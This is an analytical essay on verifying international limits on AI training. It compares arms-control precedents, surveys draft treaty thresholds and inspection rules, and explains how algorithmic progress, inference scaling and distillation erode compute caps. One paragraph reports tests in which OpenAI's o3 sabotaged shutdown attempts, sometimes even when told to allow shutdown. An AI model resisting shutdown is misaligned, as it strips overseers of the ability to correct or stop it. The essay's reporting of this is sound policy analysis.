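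Joint technical work can at least narrow disagreements about verification. From 1976 to 1996 the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from over 50 countries, met in Geneva to design and test a global system for detecting nuclear explosions. It worked by consensus, so rival governments had to accept every procedure. In its first technical test, in 1984, the group tried out an international exchange of seismic data. It decided on its third test in 1993, before formal talks on a comprehensive ban on nuclear testing began in January 1994, according to *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996). Negotiators finished the treaty in 1996 and based its monitoring system on the group's work.

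However, agreement on the instruments did not lead to agreement on the ban. Burr and Montford noted in 2003 that the United States and other major powers had still not ratified the treaty. Daley recommends a similar effort for AI but with much shorter cycles, because two decades would be far too long.

### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how precise verification can be. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed, but carried three warheads instead of one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts built a detector that told the two apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to operations. Both sides had agreed in advance on the one narrow question they would use the measurement to answer. The treaty, which lasted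 until 2019, eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles but did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total. The parties exchanged data twice a year and could make up to 18 on-site inspections annually. The treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage. Stored warheads make breakout, a rapid expansion past the limits, possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading every available warhead, and that the United States could load hundreds onto its bombers within days or weeks.

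Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. Using satellites and other remote sensors, the United States continued to judge that Russia had made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits, but it could not rule out a small violation. For 2024 it concluded that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number.

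The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits had followed by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

### Nuclear material, chemicals and germs

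Civilian technology is harder to police than missiles because the inspected state has a legitimate use for it. The same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks the nuclear material. Its inspectors check how much there is, how enriched it is, and whether any is missing, so they often don't have to judge what a government intends.

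Inspection works best at sites the inspectors know about. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found violations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted tighter limits and extensive monitoring in return for relief from those sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 even though inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to breach the limits as American sanctions returned.

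The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright but allows small amounts of the banned chemicals for purposes such as medicine and research. Its inspectors oversee the destruction of declared stockpiles and make routine visits, including to commercial chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, probably because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing and might have to reveal how it came by its suspicion. The power may have deterred some cheating, but it did not stop Syria, which used chemical weapons while a member and lost some of its rights under the convention for doing so. If an AI agreement relied on challenge inspections to find hidden data centres, its members could easily be just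 as reluctant to demand them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Its members share information voluntarily and consult each other about suspicions. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk gave outsiders an early clue, but Chayes (2021) notes in *Arms Control and Verification* that its cause remained a mystery until relations with Moscow improved.

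Wasil and colleagues take the Soviet biological weapons programme as evidence that an agreement needs verification. The contrast with Iran supports a narrower conclusion, that verification can help investigate a violation it failed to detect. Nuclear inspectors also missed Iran's secret programme, but after a tip-off they had the authority to investigate and a record of declared material to compare with what they found. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had neither that authority nor such a record. Later attempts to add inspections to the convention failed, partly because the United States feared they would expose its companies' trade secrets.

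### What the treaties left alone

Nearly all the rules that governments managed to check covered objects or materials that inspectors could count, rather than research or general know-how. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, trace this pattern to the treaties of 1868 to 1936, which restricted gas shells, bombers, submarines and warships but not the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of biological weapons and also their development, which its members can't verify.

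A weapon's danger only partly explains how strictly treaties verified it. In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deep inspectors' access went and whether inspections were automatic. New START scored 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored only 14 points above the others. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, in which two equal rivals each had reason to demand rigorous checks of the other. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose, so small differences between treaties mean little. However, the gap between the missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention is too wide for the weights to explain.

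When an agreement relies on counting objects, competition moves to whatever the definition leaves out. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas delivered by projectiles, but the wording allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Nuclear testing moved underground after the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not cover underground tests. A rule on large AI training runs would give developers a similar reason to put more effort into post-training and inference.

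Lamberth and Scharre describe one way to keep a ban from becoming obsolete as technology advances, which is to define the banned weapon by its purpose. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons specifically designed to blind and sets no limit on a laser's power, so it still applies as lasers improve. The ban has held so far, but blinding lasers had little military value, and inspectors have little to measure when a rule depends on a weapon's purpose.

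### How far the record carries over to AI

The strongest argument for the nuclear analogy is that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, hard to make, and countable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. One preparation is a secure and affordable way to check what chips have been doing without exposing private information. The other is to start early with an incomplete verification system that has enough legal authority for governments to close its gaps quickly once they want to. Uranium safeguards also suggest that a rule can regulate dual-use technology by its quantity, regardless of its purpose, as a compute threshold would.

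The comparison with past arms control fails once a model has been trained, because its weights can be copied. Uranium can't be duplicated, so inspectors can weigh it and notice when some is missing. They can also watch a country destroy a missile and know that missile is gone. If they watch a laboratory delete a model's weights, the laboratory could still have a copy on another drive.

The mixing of civilian and military work in data centres is a less serious objection to inspection than it first appears. Such a data centre is somewhat like a chemical plant, and chemical companies accept routine inspections, though these address a fairly specific question about listed substances. Biotechnology companies had more to lose from inspectors seeing their processes, and the United States supported their objections. AI laboratories would probably accept a count of their chips more readily than an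 examination of their training code.

A missile limit could stay useful for decades, but a limit on AI chips would become outdated much sooner as training methods improve. Private companies lead AI development, so governments would have to negotiate over an industry they don't run.

Even if inspectors could check everything, states might not want an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which makes agreements on AI less likely. Limits on nuclear missiles are the major exception, but Daley points out that some of them depended on both superpowers accepting rough parity and their own vulnerability, which a government expecting a lasting lead in AI would not do.

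The treaties with the most intrusive mutual inspections were between Washington and Moscow. China has rejected numerical limits on its nuclear arsenal, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. The federation suggests that nuclear powers could instead agree to make their missile launchers and bombers easier to count by satellite. A similar arrangement for AI might help governments count data centres, but they could not use satellites to see what the chips inside were computing.

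## Which AI systems the draft agreements would cover

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit AI training, and the largest training run they would allow differs by a factor of 1,000 between drafts. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed set numerical limits. The others focus on verification methods and leave the numbers to negotiators.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The other three proposals, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The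 table gives their limits as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. Some limits apply to training compute, in FLOP, and others to hardware speed, in FLOP per second. Speed is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Speed forbidden above | Hardware needs monitoring or a licence above |
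|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

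Raising the exponent by one multiplies the limit by ten. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs as large as either. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid a new run the size of GPT-4's but not one the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Miotti and Aguirre would let a licensed developer use up to 50 times as much compute as GPT-4 took.

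The speed limits determine how long a developer would need to break the rules. The fastest hardware Miotti and colleagues allow would take more than three years at full speed to reach the forbidden 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give other countries time to notice and respond. Under Aguirre's limits, breaking the rules would take less than four months.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. They concede that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous either, so they set the limit low to be safe.

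### Training runs and the chips behind them

Article IV of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues lets developers train any model that takes less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show officials all its code and training data before it starts, and may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the agreement's technical body can order a pause. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is banned, but the technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

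Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, states refuse inspections that reveal as much as this access would. A Chinese inspector who could read an American laboratory's training code, for example, would learn far more than whether a training run was legal.

Inspectors can apply these rules only to chips they know about. Article V therefore requires countries to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility. The term means any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. After that they would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Companies could still own their chips, though some small clusters would have to move into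 larger data centres, where their owners could use them remotely.

Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. The United States and China could also jointly cap annual chip production so that no country could stockpile chips for a breakout.

The 16-chip threshold has to be low enough that an undeclared cluster cannot finish a forbidden training run in a practical amount of time. If each chip does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed with the 16-bit numbers often used in training, 16 chips do 6.4×10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 18 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years.

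Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient cheater, whose chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their rated speed, and run at 50 percent of that speed. Sixteen of these chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. An agreement that may have to last for decades would leave time for the longer run, even though two years is a long time in AI development. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to fall to eight chips. They also expect that finding every cluster of this size would be hard.

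### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could take those weights back. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the models but limit how much anyone could change them. Their agreement counts all further training of an older model as post-training and forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of it.

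This limit is poorly matched to the 16-chip threshold. On Scher and colleagues' own assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, so the owner would be breaking the rules, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. A cluster too slow to train a powerful model from scratch could still make large changes to a downloaded one.

The agreement also lets people keep running existing models. Article VII puts inspectors and monitoring equipment in declared data centres, mainly to make sure the chips there are not used for forbidden training. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is being used for, the owner has to switch it off. Military and intelligence data centres are not exempt, but they could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might find this unfair.

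They focused on training partly because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. That reasoning already looked outdated by June 2026, when *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicted that AI systems would do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. If so, inspectors would need to know what the models in a data centre were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more invasive and might be impossible.

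### Who can order an inspection

An executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement by consensus. Article X allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and requires the country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the council's consensus, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to let two rivals check each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto.

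Scher and colleagues partly make up for it by proposing that both countries run their own intelligence efforts and that the technical body give them everything it learns. Whistleblowers and their families could also claim asylum abroad.

If a country had credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let it respond with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after someone bombed its data centres. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its covered chips first. Scher and colleagues found no precedent for such a demanding exit rule.

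They do not expect any government to sign this soon. They describe one possible route in stages, beginning with joint declarations. In the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and size of their data centres. Limits and inspections would come later.

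### Three narrower designs

That second stage resembles Daley's reference case, in which large training runs are declared and monitored but not capped. His design needs to cover only the activity that would alarm a rival most, because its purpose is to give warning. It leaves out existing models, research, inference and any training below the threshold. Daley thinks both sides might want such a deal if avoiding an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise mattered more to them than secrecy. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. Penalties could start with extra inspections or the loss of market access, which are much more credible threats than air strikes.

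A company could get around even this modest bilateral rule by renting chips in a third country and training there, so Daley expects a working version to need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

Harack and colleagues compare five families of agreement instead of recommending one:

- Sharing knowledge, for example about AI risks. Countries could verify this today, provided the giver accepts some risk of misuse.
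- Sharing resources such as chips, with the same condition.
- Pooling resources in a joint project. This is also verifiable today, because the members of a shared institution can see what it does.
- Preparing to detect and respond to emergencies. Countries could not verify this today if it meant spotting an emergency inside a computer system, but might be able to after five years of serious effort.
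- Regulating AI. Rules for data centres are unverifiable today but should be verifiable after five years of serious effort, unlike most rules for AI-enabled weapons.

Every limit in the table above belongs to the last family, so on this assessment no country could verify any of them yet. The five-year forecast is more encouraging because Harack and colleagues deliberately chose unfavourable assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that training methods improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. But the forecast depends on equipment that engineers would first have to build and install, and on a data centre that both sides trust.

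Belfield's plan covers more stages of a model's life but fewer developers. It would begin with national laws. A company planning a frontier training run would notify its government, and later would have to assess the risks and obtain approval. It would also have to protect the weights from theft and submit the finished model to independent tests before release. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips. An international agency would make the national rules consistent and check that companies followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Countries would have a reason to join because only those with certified rules could import advanced chips.

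Belfield expects this system to deal with only five to ten large companies. He also argues that the supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

The bargain works best on countries that must import their chips. Scher and colleagues point out that China has a growing chip industry, so the offer would do less to win over the country whose participation matters most to Washington. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep requiring more compute, and he says his case would be much weaker if they did not.

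### Why some authors would restrict research

Under a limit on compute, developers can still improve models through better algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea." Article VIII covers research on much better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

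Inspectors would struggle to find such research by looking for chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites work by Peter Barnett on the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, anyone could own twice that many without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to find out which are worth using.

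People may be easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and the number of people able to advance the frontier is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. Most would probably obey a legal ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* offers an informal guess that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Tracking researchers will matter less as AI systems take over their work.

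The same paper lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, for checking a research ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, and some of these intrude on privacy much more than others. Rewarding whistleblowers intrudes on few people, but intelligence agencies might intercept researchers' communications and question people close to them, and investigators with an international warrant could search homes and computers. The list also includes polygraphs, despite the lack of scientific evidence that they are reliable for screening.

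Another twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Inspectors could work there full time, oversee monitoring software on employees' computers, and review research plans and results. Some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. These measures burden employees and companies with trade secrets to protect. An AI system that reviewed all the code and reported only suspected violations would reveal less to human inspectors, but they would need to know that it had received all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

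Five mechanisms check how declared chips are used. They include reviews of training runs and training data, and automated filters on all user prompts and model responses. The filters would affect the privacy of far more people than any other item on the list. They would also miss a project with its own hidden chips, and running a capable model takes relatively few chips.

The last three mechanisms are meant to prevent the development or spread of models that can do AI research and the methods behind them. They involve less surveillance but more secrecy, since companies would have to stop publishing some weights and techniques.

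*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated review as the best way to monitor declared ones. It also warns that governments could misuse many of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A compute threshold carries much less of that danger because a government can enforce it without monitoring individual scientists. That is a good reason to leave research restrictions out of an agreement unless the other limits clearly can't work without them.

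### The case against any agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects all of these designs. Dodge is a defence scholar, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat. In their view, American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements.

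This is a good argument against a treaty that relies on each country to police itself, but the designs above are meant for parties that distrust each other, so they include monitoring. Versailles is also an odd example of failed verification, because Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. An AI agreement could fail the same way, however good its inspectors were.

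The strongest objection is that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so a rule that slows everyone down helps China catch up. This is largely right about a cap on training. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and accept it because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely has little reason to accept that loss. The objection is weaker against Daley's design, which would let the United States keep building, although China would get warning of each large American training run.

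Dodge and Hochberg also call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of this part of their article.) Like Vaynman and Volpe, they stress that one model can serve both harmless and hostile purposes, and they add that an inspector would see no change when a user switched between them. Belfield answered a similar objection in 2024. He wrote that a finished model is intangible, but training one at the frontier takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which governments can monitor. So Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong against rules about how people use a model, but much weaker against rules about large training runs.

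Dodge and Hochberg go further and claim that computing time, weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped at all. Harack and colleagues would agree that countries can't yet inspect or cap computing time, but they expect that to change with a few years of work. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also requires someone to keep track of chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, and access to them through the cloud. Their article describes how badly this works at present. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

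If smuggled chips can defeat a treaty, they can also weaken export controls, which give nobody the right to inspect a Chinese data centre. But export controls still slow China down when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that China evades could restrain only the United States.

They can also point to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. The United States helped other countries develop civilian nuclear power, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a fair objection to Belfield's agency, which would promote access to AI as well as inspect it. It hardly applies to Daley's design, which involves no sharing of technology, or to Scher and colleagues' agreement, which would keep AI chips away from countries that refused to join.

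Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible. Yet they also report that in tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still resisted in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but o3 is an American model, and denying chips to China would not make it safer.

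## How long a frontier-only rule keeps working

A rule that covers only frontier models or the largest training runs lets everyone else keep improving their models, so it works only while the capabilities the parties fear require a model that the rule covers. The draft agreements forbid training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Measurements of how quickly models below such limits catch up differ widely, but even the slowest rates are fast compared with the life of a treaty.

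### How far behind everyone else is

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

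This test is lenient toward open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of statistical re-runs, so a model that is probably worse can still pass. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the comparison omits some of the systems a rival would worry about most.

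Another way to measure the lag is to count the months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. In 2026 this gives roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. These figures come from only about 110 data points on 17 benchmarks and depend on judgement calls about which untested models would have reached a score first. Some outside companies that host open models may also run them badly, which would exaggerate the private lag. Still, eight to ten months is probably the better guide for an arms control agreement, because a rival cares about what a model can do on tasks nobody prepared it for.

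Open models that run on ordinary hardware are also not far behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve on a ranking based on users' preferences. The estimate assumes that the owner compresses the model's weights and works with fairly short texts. Long chains of reasoning leave less memory for the model. Developers of small models are also more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

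*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks a more expensive machine, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks, with no increase in memory. The 2026 model runs on it in a heavily compressed version, which may perform worse than its score suggests.

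Using a model of a given quality also keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost fell much faster in its example, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. That score cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

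Better models explain only part of this fall. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cheaper hardware contributes about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms about 3-fold for open-weight models. Companies may also be accepting lower profits. Lower prices don't help anyone train a forbidden model, but they mean a capability that only a government or a large company could afford to use widely may be within reach of a small group a year or two later.

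### Why the same capability needs less compute each year

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. For example, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the company's 2020 model GPT-3, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. The low figure comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months. That study covers only pretraining, the main training run, so it omits the gains developers have since made from post-training.

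The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which analyzes models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several benchmark scores, it takes the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The median result is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold each year, while a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The data are very noisy, with one score level giving a 2-fold fall and another 30,000-fold. The author estimated a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. A critic who considered the method unreliable still predicted a fall of about 13-fold for one of the models in the data.

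Unlike the 3-fold figure, the 60-fold figure also measures catch-up, which is how soon others can match a leader's earlier result with much less compute. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods or copy its model's answers, so catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. A compute threshold fails when others can catch up while staying below it, so 3-fold is probably too low a rate for judging how long a threshold will last. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, including post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

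Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and an agreement forbids training above 10²⁴. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer can train the capability legally after log(10) / log(*r*) years. The last column of the table shows how long the requirement takes to fall to 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, could do that much training in 73 days.

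| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Below 10²⁴ FLOP after | Below 10²³ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The parties could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but at the 10-fold rate they would have to cut it by a factor of ten each time, and each cut would bring smaller data centres and more developers under the rule. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable at some point, for example when one consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

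A cap on training might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design was 6-fold in tiny runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. If most progress works like this, much of it comes from the growth of training runs, and an agreement that stopped that growth would slow progress too.

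That would help a treaty, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for large models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. They also leave out better data and post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress.

A cap also would not stop researchers from finding new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It finds that researchers could still have developed about half of them if they had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the compute in the smallest run that would need approval under Scher and colleagues' agreement. Nine of the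 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those had to be tested on many chips at once.

Barnett counted only published experiments. Including failed attempts and later full-scale tests would raise the totals, and the study also excludes post-training and the leading laboratories' secret work. The total operations required are also rising about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would slow research more than it would have in the past. But researchers short of chips would waste fewer of them.

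### Capability added after training

Developers can also get better results from a model by using more compute when they run it, which is called inference scaling. They can let it reason for longer, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or set many copies to work on one problem.

OpenAI did this on a very large scale in 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and announced the result that September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*). About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that can plan and carry out long tasks, found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). One agent would have needed about a century to work that many hours. This was all inference, so it would not have counted towards a limit on training compute.

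OpenAI presumably started with one of its best models, so the run doesn't show that inference can replace a large training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that inference can replace some training compute. A capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, a developer could reach a capability with a hundredth of the training compute that inspectors associate with it.

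Ansari compared three sets of government rules that use training thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Britain's approach is voluntary and less precise. Someone could therefore run a model trained below the thresholds on 100,000 chips without triggering any of them.

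Rules on inference are technically possible. Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models, and commercial providers already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and an agreement between rival states has to cover that case.

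Barnett points out that if inference becomes dangerous only in very large amounts, dangerous inference may require large clusters that an agreement already monitors. That would help inspectors, but they would have to check what those clusters were doing, not just whether they were training a model. They would also have to keep adjusting what counts as large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit set in H100-equivalents would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

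### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation transfers a capability from one model to another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities but took 3 percent of the compute to train. At the same ratio, copying a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 3×10²³ FLOP, below a limit of 10²⁴. Frontier models are much larger and do many more things, so that ratio may not hold for them.

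In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Chinese companies reached the models partly through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around geographic restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it has made their development much faster and cheaper.

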